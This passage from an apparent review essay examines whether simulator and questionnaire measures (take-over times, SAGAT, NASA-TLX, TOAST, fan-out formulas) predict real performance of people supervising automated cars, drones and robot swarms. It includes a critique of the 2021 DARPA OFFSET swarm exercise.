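When a car does issue a request, it may come much later than in most experiments. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars left their lanes, one with an average of 0.56 seconds' notice and the other with 0.47. The fastest average take-over time in Zhang and colleagues' collection was 0.69 seconds, so even a simulator with large errors would be accurate enough to show that those warnings were too short.

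### When relative validity is enough

Suppose a carmaker is choosing between a warning that includes a sound and one that only shows a message on the dashboard. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster on average with a sound, though only a handful of studies made the comparison. The carmaker only needs to know which warning drivers respond to faster, so the measured times don't have to be accurate.

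There is good reason to trust that ranking, because a driver who is reading can hear a sound without looking up. But none of the track and road experiments above compared types of warning, and Wintersberger and colleagues' results suggest that a difference of more than a second in simulators can nearly disappear in a real car. Researchers would therefore still have to demonstrate relative validity for the designs being compared.

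A regulator setting a minimum time budget needs simulator results with absolute validity. Earlier reviews, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, suggested that less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver and that ten seconds seems adequate. These figures may be longer than necessary if drivers respond more slowly in simulators than on real roads, or dangerously short if they are more alert in simulators.

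The regulator cannot apply a single correction to the simulator times. In Eriksson and colleagues' experiment, the median simulator time was 1.48 times the road time for taking control and 1.32 times for handing it over, but the take-over times in Pipkorn and colleagues' first track experiment needed almost no correction.

A minimum time budget also has to protect slow drivers, and typical response times are a poor guide to the slowest ones. Response times often roughly follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. Fitting such a curve to the middle half of the motorway times implies that only one response in a thousand would take longer than about 7.3 seconds. The slowest of fewer than 150 took 15.4 seconds, which would be almost impossible under the fitted curve. That driver was under no pressure to hurry, so the delay was not a failure.

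Small road studies also leave the question open. All 30 drivers whom Pipkorn and colleagues studied in real traffic responded within ten seconds, but the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten. Pipkorn notes that United Nations rules require an automated car to bring itself to a safe stop if the driver does not respond. That makes a slow response less dangerous, though a car that stops in traffic can also be a hazard.

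Liang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed time budget with one the car sets by predicting how long the driver needs in that situation and adding a safety margin. This would help slow drivers without giving everyone an unnecessarily long budget, but it would require accurate predictions for individuals. Eriksson and colleagues' sorted lists contain no evidence about individuals, and in Groeger and Murphy's study of ordinary driving, simulator scores did not identify the people who drove dangerously on the road.

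## Do awareness, workload and trust scores predict performance?

Take-over time measures something the driver does. Many tests of automated systems also score what operators know about the situation, how hard they feel they are working and how much they trust the machine. Developers can collect these scores in an afternoon, without waiting for an accident or a failed mission, but the scores are useful as forecasts only if they are linked to performance. Awareness is modestly linked to performance, while the link between trust and performance is doubtful. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories and simulators.

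### How the three instruments work

Mica Endsley, the engineer who devised the best-known test of situation awareness, divides awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Her Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests all three by freezing the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict and asking questions such as "What is the vehicle's current speed?" A remote operator of a delivery van might also have to say whether the van is gaining on a cyclist (understanding) and whether it will reach the junction before the lights change (projection). The tester checks the answers against the simulator's records.

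In an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask questions while the task continues and record how long the answers take. A pilot can't pause a real aircraft to answer questions, and Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* that freezing the task is a serious limitation outside a simulator.

NASA's Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, measures workload. People who have just finished a task rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. The item for mental demand is "How mentally demanding was the task?" In the full version, they also look at all 15 possible pairs of these six dimensions and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The final score is an average of the six ratings, weighted by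 how often the person chose each dimension. Here are invented answers from someone supervising drones:

| Dimension | Rating out of 100 | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The weighted score is 65, while a simple average of the six ratings would be 48.

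In trust questionnaires, people rate how much they agree with statements about a system. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, has nine statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Four are about understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five are about performance, such as "The system performs consistently". Wojton, Porter and colleagues, who introduced TOAST in 2020, found in military and civilian samples that its scores predicted scores on related psychological measures. That is a reasonable first check, but measures can correlate with each other without predicting behavior. Similarly, results from two driving simulators matched each other but did not match results from real roads.

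### Two averages for awareness

Bakdash, Marusich, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, pooled 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26. Endsley's review, also from 2021, found an average of 0.46. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, still cite that figure, and add that 89 per cent of studies found that objective measures of awareness predicted performance.

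Suppose that awareness and performance both follow bell curves. With a correlation of 0.26, about 58 per cent of operators with above-average awareness would also perform above average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. With Endsley's estimate of 0.46, the figure would be 65 per cent, which still leaves about 35 per cent of the more aware operators performing below average.

The gap between the averages comes largely from how Endsley selected results. She gave a paper full marks for prediction if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, however many others were not. Her average included only correlations that were significant or nearly so. Her review covered 243 studies, but the evidence on prediction came from only 46 papers.

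Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, calculated how likely a typical paper in Endsley's set was to find at least one significant correlation. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test on 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of being significant. The chance that at least one of three independent tests is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or 79 per cent. A moderate correlation would therefore produce a high proportion of "predictive" papers, and papers that report more correlations have more chances to find a significant one.

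Endsley's method also limits how low the average can be. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as even nearly significant, so she would have left out anything smaller. When Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the 46 papers and included all 241 correlations for which the papers gave details, the average fell to 0.29.

Endsley justified her selection by arguing that not all awareness is relevant to all performance. Knowing the aircraft's altitude should help a pilot avoid a mountain but has little to do with how clearly the pilot speaks on the radio. If researchers correlate every measure of awareness with every measure of performance, the irrelevant pairs will lower the average correlation. Endsley and Sasangohar reasonably make the same criticism of Bakdash and colleagues' work. But Endsley used the results to decide which pairs were relevant, and by that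 method almost any questionnaire would appear to predict performance. In a fair test, researchers would list the relevant pairs before seeing the data.

The figure of 0.29 may also be too high. Bakdash and colleagues found 139 further results in 14 of the papers that the original researchers had tested but not reported in detail, typically because they were not significant. The larger meta-analysis included estimates for such missing results, which may partly explain why its average is lower. But noise in either measure weakens a correlation, so the underlying link could be somewhat stronger than 0.26. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, also describes the association with task performance as moderate.

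The spread of correlations between awareness and performance matters more than the average. Bakdash and colleagues' meta-analysis put the plausible range for individual correlations between −0.15 and 0.60, so awareness may predict performance well in one task and not at all in another. Physical ability is one possible reason. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, mentions evidence from sport that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because players also have to be fast and strong. The relationship may also be curved, as Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*. If extra awareness stops helping beyond a certain point, for instance, a straight-line correlation can be low even though a minimum of awareness is essential.

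These results don't show how well the scores predict performance on real missions. The notes to the 2021 data, in metadat's *Dataset on Situation Awareness and Task Performance Associations*, describe behavioural experiments. Their examples of performance are the number of collisions in a simulated drive and an expert's rating of how someone handled conflicts in simulated air traffic control. The 0.26 correlation therefore mostly links two results from the same test. The correlation between awareness and field performance is probably weaker. It would be about 0.13 if simulator and field performance correlated at 0.5 and awareness had no other connection with field performance.

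SAGAT may still be the best choice for testers who need to measure awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found more evidence of validity for it than for most of the 38 tools it identified, and recommends it as current best practice. In studies that used it as intended, SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness, for example between two displays, 94 per cent of the time. But it is easier to show that operators are more aware with one display than to show that they will crash less. Armed forces often want to show both, and *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that military testers have no single standard way of measuring awareness.

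### Workload can rise while performance holds steady

NASA-TLX is far more popular than any test of awareness. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues call it the dominant tool for measuring mental workload, with more than 19,000 citations, and say such questionnaires are popular because they are easy to use and appear to measure what they are meant to. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, based it on 16 experiments that ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. They studied what makes people feel loaded rather than how to predict their performance.

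A good measure of workload shouldn't track performance perfectly. Suppose two drone supervisors both find every target, but one is relaxed and the other is at her limit. Only the second will start missing targets when another drone is added. Their performance scores are identical, so the workload score is useful because it distinguishes them. A high workload score might also go with good performance, if the people who try hardest do best, or with bad performance, if the task is overwhelming them.

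One of the six NASA-TLX ratings is people's own assessment of how well they did, which creates a further problem. Someone who has just seen a simulated convoy destroyed will presumably rate their performance as poor, which raises the workload score. Part of any correlation between NASA-TLX and performance may therefore reflect people's knowledge of the result. *Associations among workload dimensions, performance, and situational characteristics* (Hertzum, 2022), a review of 384 papers, found that the six ratings are associated with one another, so leaving out the performance rating may not remove the problem completely.

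Joost de Winter and Yke Bas Eisma, who work in human factors themselves, argued in 2024 that the field's research relies on invalid concepts, and their criticism included NASA-TLX. Endsley and Sasangohar reply that researchers have studied the differences between workload measures extensively, and that each measure captures different aspects of how people experience a task. That is a good defence of NASA-TLX as a record of experience, but it doesn't show that a supervisor who scores 65 will do worse on a mission than one who scores 50.

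### Trust in the system and use of the system

Trust is supposed to matter because people who trust a system will rely on it. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether TOAST scores correlate with people's actual choices to use a system. They recruited 294 people online to play a game that involved sorting full bullet cartridges from empty casings. An automated assistant could sort the items for them, and was right 90 per cent of the time for half the participants and 60 per cent for the rest. In the last part of the game, participants decided before each block of four items whether to use the assistant or sort the items themselves. The penalty for a mistake varied from 1 to 100 points.

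TOAST scores reflected how good Helper was. After the first round of sorting, they fell among people with the 60 per cent version and held steady among those with the 90 per cent version. But final TOAST scores had essentially no correlation with the measure of reliance (−0.03). With 294 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.08, so a small sample can't explain this.

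The measure of reliance might be at fault. Porter and Fealing calculated how steeply each person's use of manual sorting rose as the penalty increased. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would get the same slope, zero. Each slope was also based on at most 15 choices, in a game where people could win at most an extra dollar. Counting how often each person used Helper would have been a better test of TOAST.

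In a presentation three months earlier, Porter and Fealing had recommended TOAST for evaluating anyone's trust in any system, and for predicting when operators will misuse a system or refuse to use it. The experiment does not support the second use. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, observe that designers routinely treat a high trust score as a goal, even though trust may not perfectly predict reliance.

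Even a questionnaire that predicted reliance perfectly might not predict performance. Sorting bullets is easy, so a participant who relied on the 60 per cent Helper would usually do worse than one who ignored it. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system and would probably have rated it highly. To forecast performance, a tester would need to know whether operators trust the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which a single average score doesn't measure.

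### Guarding servers on a campus and on a screen

Most of this research compares scores within one setting. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) measured awareness, workload and trust in two settings, a university campus and a virtual copy of it. Twenty-eight people took part, 14 in each.

Participants had to protect two computer servers in different buildings. A small wheeled robot patrolled each server room, sent video to a monitoring room and alerted the participant's phone when it detected a "hacker", who needed 30 seconds at the keyboard to take over the server. The participant could stop an attack by coming within a metre of the hacker. The servers also kept heating up. Participants could cool a server from the monitoring room until it reached 80°C, but after that they had to go to the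 server in person.

The virtual version ran on an ordinary screen. The researchers built it from the buildings' plans, gave the robots the same speed and patrol routes, and set each participant's virtual walking speed to match their real one. Everyone completed three 15-minute trials. Researchers paused each trial four times to ask SAGAT questions, and participants filled in NASA-TLX and a trust questionnaire afterwards.

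The table gives results from the final trial. A mean rank comes from ranking all 28 people together, so each group would have a mean rank of 14.5 if the groups did not differ. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect.

| Measure | Campus | Virtual copy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture score, based on time under hackers' control | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
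| Awareness (mean rank) | 14.2 | 14.8 | 0.84 |
| Trust (mean rank) | 15.4 | 13.6 | 0.58 |
| Overall workload (out of 100) | 70 | 58 | 0.046 |
| Mental demand (mean rank) | 10.2 | 18.8 | 0.004 |
| Physical demand (mean rank) | 19.9 | 9.1 | below 0.001 |

Scores for overheating did not differ significantly either. But participants described different ways of working when they thought aloud and in interviews. On campus, they mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens. In the virtual version, they more often patrolled and tried to guess where the next hacker would appear. Campus participants called the robots "pagers" and "glorified security cameras", while virtual participants spoke of assistants and teammates.

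Dallas and colleagues conclude that virtual simulations are a "high-fidelity proxy" for performance and general human factors, although people may reach the same results in different ways. The caveat is better supported than the main claim.

### What 28 people can show

A study with 14 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. It would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four.

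The virtual group's average capture score was 0.028 higher than the campus group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of about −0.03 to 0.09. If 1 is a perfect score, the campus group fell 0.12 short of it. The data are therefore compatible both with no difference and with a virtual version that removes most of that shortfall. As with the Vienna drivers' ratings of lane guidance, a non-significant difference is not evidence that the two settings are equivalent.

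The trust result has another weakness, because Dallas and colleagues used 14 items from a 40-item questionnaire, chosen for their relevance to the scenario. That is sensible, but *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines another popular trust scale, warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it.

Dallas and colleagues also report that awareness predicted performance in the virtual version but not on campus. They fitted separate regressions for the two groups, which estimate how much performance changes as awareness rises:

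| Outcome | Virtual slope | Campus slope |
|---|---|---|
| Capture score | 0.715 (p = 0.016) | −1.849 (p = 0.098) |
| Overheating score | 0.683 (p = 0.029) | 0.197 (p = 0.569) |

Finding one significant slope and one non-significant slope does not show that the two differ. The researchers needed to test the difference itself, which can be done roughly from the published figures. Dividing each slope by the t-value that matches its p-value gives its standard error. For overheating, the slopes differ by 0.49 with a standard error of about 0.42, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

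For the capture score, the gap is 2.56 with a standard error of about 1.03, which passes the usual significance test. But this result is only credible if the campus slope is, and that slope implies that guards who knew more about the situation let hackers hold the rooms for longer. If the slopes are standardised, as the paper's notation suggests, a value as extreme as −1.85 is often a sign that a model has too many overlapping predictors for its data. The regressions apparently used awareness, trust, workload and presence (the feeling of being there) to explain the scores of 14 people.

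Also, only two of the 16 slopes (four predictors, two outcomes and two groups) were significant. If none of the predictors mattered and the tests were independent, two or more would still be significant about one time in five. The finding is worth testing again with more people, but a developer shouldn't rely on it yet.

The difference in strategy is more believable, though the evidence for it also has weaknesses. The two researchers who coded the interviews knew which group each person belonged to, and the paper doesn't report how many people used each strategy. But walking between buildings is tiring in reality and not on a screen, so people on the real campus had a good reason to stay put. The workload ratings fit that explanation. Virtual participants also complained that their characters walked too slowly, even though the characters moved at the participants' own walking speed.

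The virtual version could mislead someone choosing a design, such as a company deciding whether to pay for better cameras on the robots. Better cameras might help a lot on campus, where people spent most of their time watching the video, but appear to make little difference in the virtual copy, where people were out patrolling. This could happen even if the two settings had identical average scores with the current cameras.

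### Earlier comparisons of virtual and physical robots

Dallas and colleagues summarise earlier studies with similarly mixed results. Plomin and colleagues found no significant difference in reported or behavioural trust between a real robot and virtual ones. Horsch and colleagues gave people identical search-and-rescue tasks in both settings and found no significant difference in awareness. However, Adami and colleagues found that people who trained in virtual reality to operate a construction robot had higher awareness than those who trained on the real machine.

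The trainees who learned virtually in Adami and colleagues' study had also experienced robot failures that were too dangerous to stage physically. Dallas and colleagues infer that awareness depends on the range of events people encounter, not on the medium. That fits the Boeing case, in which the missing alarms mattered more than the simulator's realism. But the inference is a strong one to draw from two non-significant results and one comparison in which the medium and the events changed together.

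The evidence on workload is no more consistent. Sakib and colleagues found that a virtual drone task was more mentally demanding than the physical version, which matches Dallas and colleagues' ratings of mental demand, but Adami and colleagues found no significant difference in workload.

Dallas and colleagues' campus trials were also a staged game, in which volunteers earned $10 to $15 and people pretended to be hackers. The trials resemble security guards' real work more than the on-screen version does, but no one has compared either version with that work.

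### When the mission score is also unvalidated

How much a correlation with performance means depends on how performance was measured. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 students, most with military training, commanded three simulated drones that searched for missiles along a convoy's route. An eye-tracker monitored where they looked, and if they missed an important change for three seconds, the display highlighted it. Participants scored significantly higher with this help, though the improvement was clear only among those who had already done the task once without it.

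The mission score was a weighted total. The convoy's remaining health counted for 50 per cent, completion time for 35 per cent and the number of late air strikes the commander reported for 15 per cent. The researchers chose the weights to match the priorities they had given participants. Here is how two invented commanders would compare, with each part already converted to a score out of 100:

| Commander | Convoy health | Speed | Late strikes | Total at 50/35/15 | Total at 70/15/15 |
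|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 40 | 80 | 71 | 81 |
| Fast | 60 | 95 | 80 | 75 | 68 |

Under the study's weights, the fast commander scores higher despite losing four times as much of the convoy's health. If health counts for 70 per cent and speed for 15, the careful commander scores much higher. Both sets of weights put the convoy first, and the simulator provides no way to determine which set is right.

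Jei and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not a validated measure of human performance. Validating it would mean checking it against something outside the simulator, such as experienced officers' rankings of the same missions or, better, the results of real convoys. Until then, an army could select commanders using a questionnaire that predicts the mission score perfectly and end up with the ones who lose more trucks.

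## One operator, many vehicles: capacity estimates and field exercises

In Jei and colleagues' experiment, the students each commanded three drones to search for missiles. Armed forces and robot companies want one person to supervise far more, and since the early 2000s researchers have tried to calculate how many a person can handle from timings taken in simulators. Their best-known formula has not reliably predicted results, even in a simulator. In a 2021 field exercise, single commanders supervised swarms of around 100 real and virtual robots, but the researchers measured the commanders' workload in much more detail than mission success.

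### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can supervise effectively. The formula uses three durations:

- Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level.
- Interaction time is how long the operator takes to understand a vehicle's situation, decide what to do and give the command.
- Waiting time is how long a vehicle that needs help goes without it, because the operator is busy or hasn't noticed.

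Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 60 seconds before it needs 20 seconds of attention. While it flies, the operator has time to help three others, so the fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4. If each drone also waits 20 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls to 60/40 + 1 = 2.5.

Olsen and Goodrich proposed the capacity formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), without including waiting time. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) and had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones each. Drones waited mostly because operators had not noticed they were needed, which accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

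Including these delays cut the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. One version highlighted future busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble.

Everyone in the experiment supervised four drones, so the results could not show whether the lower estimates were right. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as giving an upper limit, not an exact forecast.

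The formula also counts all waiting as lost operator time, which makes sense when the operator was looking at the wrong screen but not when the operator was helping another drone. In the example, each drone's full cycle lasts 100 seconds, so a fully occupied operator could help five drones, although each would spend a fifth of its time waiting. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a drone while it waits.

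A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done, either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. If the drones in the example flew at half speed, they could go 120 seconds without attention, and the fan-out would rise from 4 to 7. But each command would still move a drone the same distance, and the operator would still give one command every 20 seconds, so the seven slow drones would cover no more ground than the four fast ones.

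### Testing the formula in simulators

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 simulated robots to search a maze and measured fan-out by counting how many were moving at once. With the most capable robots, the average was 5.1. It rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles and fell to 4.0 on a lower-resolution display that forced people to scroll. Motivation also affected fan-out. Some early volunteers "just spent the time and collected their money", and fan-out was much higher once the researchers ran the trials as races with cash prizes.

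Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time on the robots alone, by giving them random goals and timing how long they made progress. These estimates were too long because, in the actual task, people stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get round an obstacle. Neglect time therefore depends on the operator as well as the robot.

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared the formula's forecasts with observed performance. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze and get out. Larger teams collected more objects but left more robots behind, so the best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object.

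The researchers then used timings from one team size at a time to predict the best team size. The original formula's prediction rose with the number of robots in the test. With only two robots, people attended to them more often than necessary, which shortened their neglect time. The prediction was right only when the timings came from teams of six or eight, and a developer who has already tested teams that large has little need for the formula.

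Adding waiting time to the formula made its forecasts fairly consistent, but too low. A formula whose forecasts are always too low could still rank designs correctly, which would give it relative validity. Crandall and Cummings tested only one design, so their experiment cannot show whether this formula ranks designs correctly.

More recently, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite error, with the two most common models overestimating fan-out. The paper's own model separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. It was more accurate in that study and in a second one with a different task, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025). Since the older models can err in either direction, a developer can't fix them with a standard correction.

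Engineers still make such forecasts from data on a single robot. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot training, estimates that ten robots would occupy one operator for between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages do not limit how many robots might need help at once. If the robots' problems were independent, two or more would need help simultaneously about 4 per cent of the time in the most demanding task. But problems often occur together, because one network failure can stop every vehicle.

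### A swarm in a mock town

That happened repeatedly in November 2021, at the final exercise of OFFSET, a robot swarm programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The exercise took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) analyse one team's results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and answer the title's question with "Yes!"

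The team's swarm of small drones and wheeled robots searched the town for printed tags that represented fighters, explosives and intelligence. Some tags could put a robot out of action. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and had no direct view of the robots.

The team completed twenty shifts and collected data on the commanders during twelve of them. Rain moved four of those twelve shifts indoors to a hotel conference room, where the team used only virtual vehicles. Two commanders took turns, one providing data for seven shifts and the other for five.

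On 16 November the team prepared 91 real vehicles, and the commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 virtual vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not necessarily all at once. The largest swarm had 140 real and 50 virtual vehicles, but two commanders shared it.

Adams and colleagues estimated workload as follows:

1. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise.
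2. Neural networks converted these measurements into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking workload.
3. The headset left no room for an eye-tracker, so the researchers took an average value for visual workload from a model of a different task, supervising one remotely piloted aircraft.
4. Every five seconds, software combined the five components into a score out of 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

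Six of the twelve shifts had no usable speech data, so the researchers used average values from the same model. The noise meter worked in only five shifts and produced good readings for 22 per cent of their data points, so the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on those readings.

The lack of visual data is probably the most serious gap, because the commanders relied heavily on what they could see. One judged vision to be the largest part of the workload. A fixed average doesn't rise when a commander has too much to look at, so the estimates could miss visual overload.

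### Overloaded commanders, completed missions

The score reached the overload range in eight of the twelve shifts. The abstract says that this happened "frequently", but the spells were short. Only 377 of the 12,181 estimates (3.1 per cent) counted as overload, which amounts to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders nevertheless completed their missions.

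The number of vehicles does not explain when overload occurred. During the longest spell of overload, hardly any real vehicles were active and the communications network had been failing. The commander was trying to command virtual vehicles through a system the team had just restarted. On 16 November, 16 per cent of estimates counted as overload while important visitors were watching, compared with 5 per cent after they left.

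The threshold may be wrong, which could explain the completed missions. The researchers took it from earlier laboratory work. They also believe stress inflated the estimates of physical workload. At 10.43 on 16 November, the overall score was 60.6, just above the threshold. The physical estimate was 62.8, although the commander was not moving enough to justify it, and the mental estimate was only 56.5. A more accurate physical estimate might have put the overall score in the normal range.

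The commanders' own workload ratings give another reason to doubt the score. The experimenter asked for these ratings about every ten minutes during the task, whereas people complete NASA-TLX afterwards. Adams and colleagues publish both the ratings and the scores for three shifts. The correlations between them work out at −0.57, 0.49 and 0.11, each based on only ten to thirteen ratings. In the first of those shifts, the score tended to fall when the commander reported more work.

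The ratings could be the less accurate measure, since busy people may not notice how busy they are. But what the commanders said afterwards did not match the estimates either. The commander with 70 per cent of the overload estimates did not recall being too overloaded to perform well. The other described feeling "red lined" when forced to choose vehicles individually, yet had no overload estimates in three of seven shifts.

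Brief overload may also have been harmless because the robots could wait. Drones that finished a task or ran into trouble flew back to the launch area on their own, and ground robots stopped until they got a new assignment. A commander who fell behind for four minutes might have delayed the mission without causing it to fail. The same delay would be disastrous for a pilot with 25 seconds to avoid another aircraft, so the exercise doesn't show that overload is safe with vehicles that need an immediate answer.

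Finally, the mission results may be too coarse to show any harm. If every mission counts as completed, no workload measure could predict which missions fail. The analysis does not compare workload with a mission score for each shift, and such a score would need to separate the commander's performance from equipment failures. On 17 November, for instance, some drones fell in high winds, and the network problems lasted about an hour and a half.

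Researchers need to solve this last problem before they can choose between the other explanations. The team's logs recorded commands, active vehicles and blocked vehicles minute by minute, so researchers could check whether vehicles stood idle for longer, or commanders made more mistakes, in the minutes after a high score. If nothing got worse, either the threshold was too low or the overload was harmless. If performance did suffer, the overload did harm that didn't show up in whether the team completed the mission.

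Some of those drawbacks could be serious. One commander had to tell virtual drones from real ones on the same display, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. One exercise without an accident doesn't show that the risk was low.

### Two commanders who built the system

Two successful commanders show that the job is possible, but they are weak evidence of how many other people could do it. Even if the two had been chosen at random, their success would be compatible with only 16 per cent of people being able to do the job. The 12,181 workload estimates don't help, because the effective sample size for a question about people is closer to two.

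The two commanders were also not typical users. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week. When a command failed to appear on the display during one shift, the commander repaired the software on the spot. A soldier who had only taken a training course would probably have had to call for help.

The commanders also had help. Colleagues changed batteries, watched for safety problems and restarted the network, and the team leader sometimes told the commander what to do next. One person gave the robots their orders, but the exercise does not show that one person could run the whole operation.

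A better test would use newly trained soldiers and record how many reached an acceptable standard, how long they took to train and how often they needed a developer's help. It would also include shifts without an audience, since the visitors affected the commander. Even then, printed tags would make targets much easier to identify than they would be in combat.

### Commands to a group

Under the formula's assumptions, one operator could supervise 100 vehicles only if each worked alone for 99 times as long as the operator spent on it. OFFSET's commanders avoided this by giving orders to groups of vehicles. They chose a play, such as "search this building", and software could select suitable vehicles and plan their routes. On 16 November, a plan of just eight plays launched the swarm.

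*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that sharing one command among many robots reduces the interaction time for each. But it is then unclear whether the fan-out formula should count groups or individual robots. Suppose a 20-second command keeps ten drones busy for 60 seconds. If the group counts as one vehicle, the operator can supervise 60/20 + 1 = 4 groups, or 40 drones. If each drone gets a two-second share of the command, the fan-out is 60/2 + 1 = 31 drones, even though the operator's job is the same.

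Some swarms don't fit the fan-out formula. A robot with no autonomy has a neglect time of almost zero, so its fan-out should be about one. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) used large simulated swarms of such robots and found tasks in which performance did not level off as the number of robots grew.

Vehicles in a group also interfere with each other. When OFFSET's commanders launched many at once, some blocked others' paths. The vehicles tried to resolve this themselves, but the commander had to intervene if they failed. Both commanders said selecting individual vehicles added to their workload, and one felt "stuck in the mud" when the automatic selection was unreliable. A person supervising 100 robots can therefore suddenly have to operate a few difficult ones while still watching the rest.

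In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) argues that the older formulas can't handle group commands because they assume that operators deal with robots one at a time. Perkins extended the newer model to cover groups and found that group commands let people supervise more robots but make it harder to see what each one is doing and to direct it. A forecast for a swarm should therefore include how often the operator will need to deal with a single robot and how long it will take to find that robot.

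### Faults and demands missing from simulation

Any such forecast depends on knowing how often vehicles will need help, and estimates from a simulator can be badly wrong. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of testing drones in three stages. Software first simulates the human in many simulated flights, then real people take over in the simulator, and finally they repeat selected tests with real drones. Before developing the method, the researchers had seen one of their drones climb to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. Among other mistakes, the pilot supervising it had left the throttle in the wrong position.

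A drone fault that reportedly appeared in about one in seven real take-offs, but never in simulation, shows the value of the last stage. If that rate is right, ten real take-offs would have a 79 per cent chance of revealing the fault, whereas no number of simulated take-offs would reveal it if the simulator left out its cause. If 100 drones took off together and each faulty one needed 20 seconds of attention, the operator would have about 14 drones to deal with, which would take nearly five minutes at the start of the mission.

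The same question applies to passenger aircraft, with fewer vehicles but much higher stakes. In July 2026 NASA and Wisk, an American company developing pilotless air taxis, ran a simulation in which one person supervised three aircraft. Nobody has yet tested its predictions in service. If each aircraft independently needed attention 5 per cent of the time, two or more would need it together only 0.7 per cent of the time. But a thunderstorm or a closed landing site could affect all three at once, so the average demand from each aircraft would be a poor predictor of the supervisor's peak workload. Testing those predictions would require service records of how often several aircraft need attention at once and how long each waits for a response.

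## Computer models in place of human operators

A storm that reaches three pilotless aircraft at once could unfold in thousands of ways, and no company can test human supervisors on all of them. Developers could instead run these cases with a computer model of the supervisor, which doesn't get tired or learn what comes next. They have used such models since the 1960s, and some now use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as the operator. The results are useful only if the model behaves as people do, and developers have often checked its behavior against the same events they used to build it.

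### Why testers replace people

Most operators do most things correctly, so a test with people may reveal very few errors. Boring, Ulrich and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Human in the Loop (VHITL)*, put the predicted chance of error at 1 in 100 or less for most actions in a nuclear control room. At a rate of 1 in 100, a crew that performs 20 actions in a session has an 82 per cent chance of making no errors. Seeing ten errors would take about 1,000 actions.

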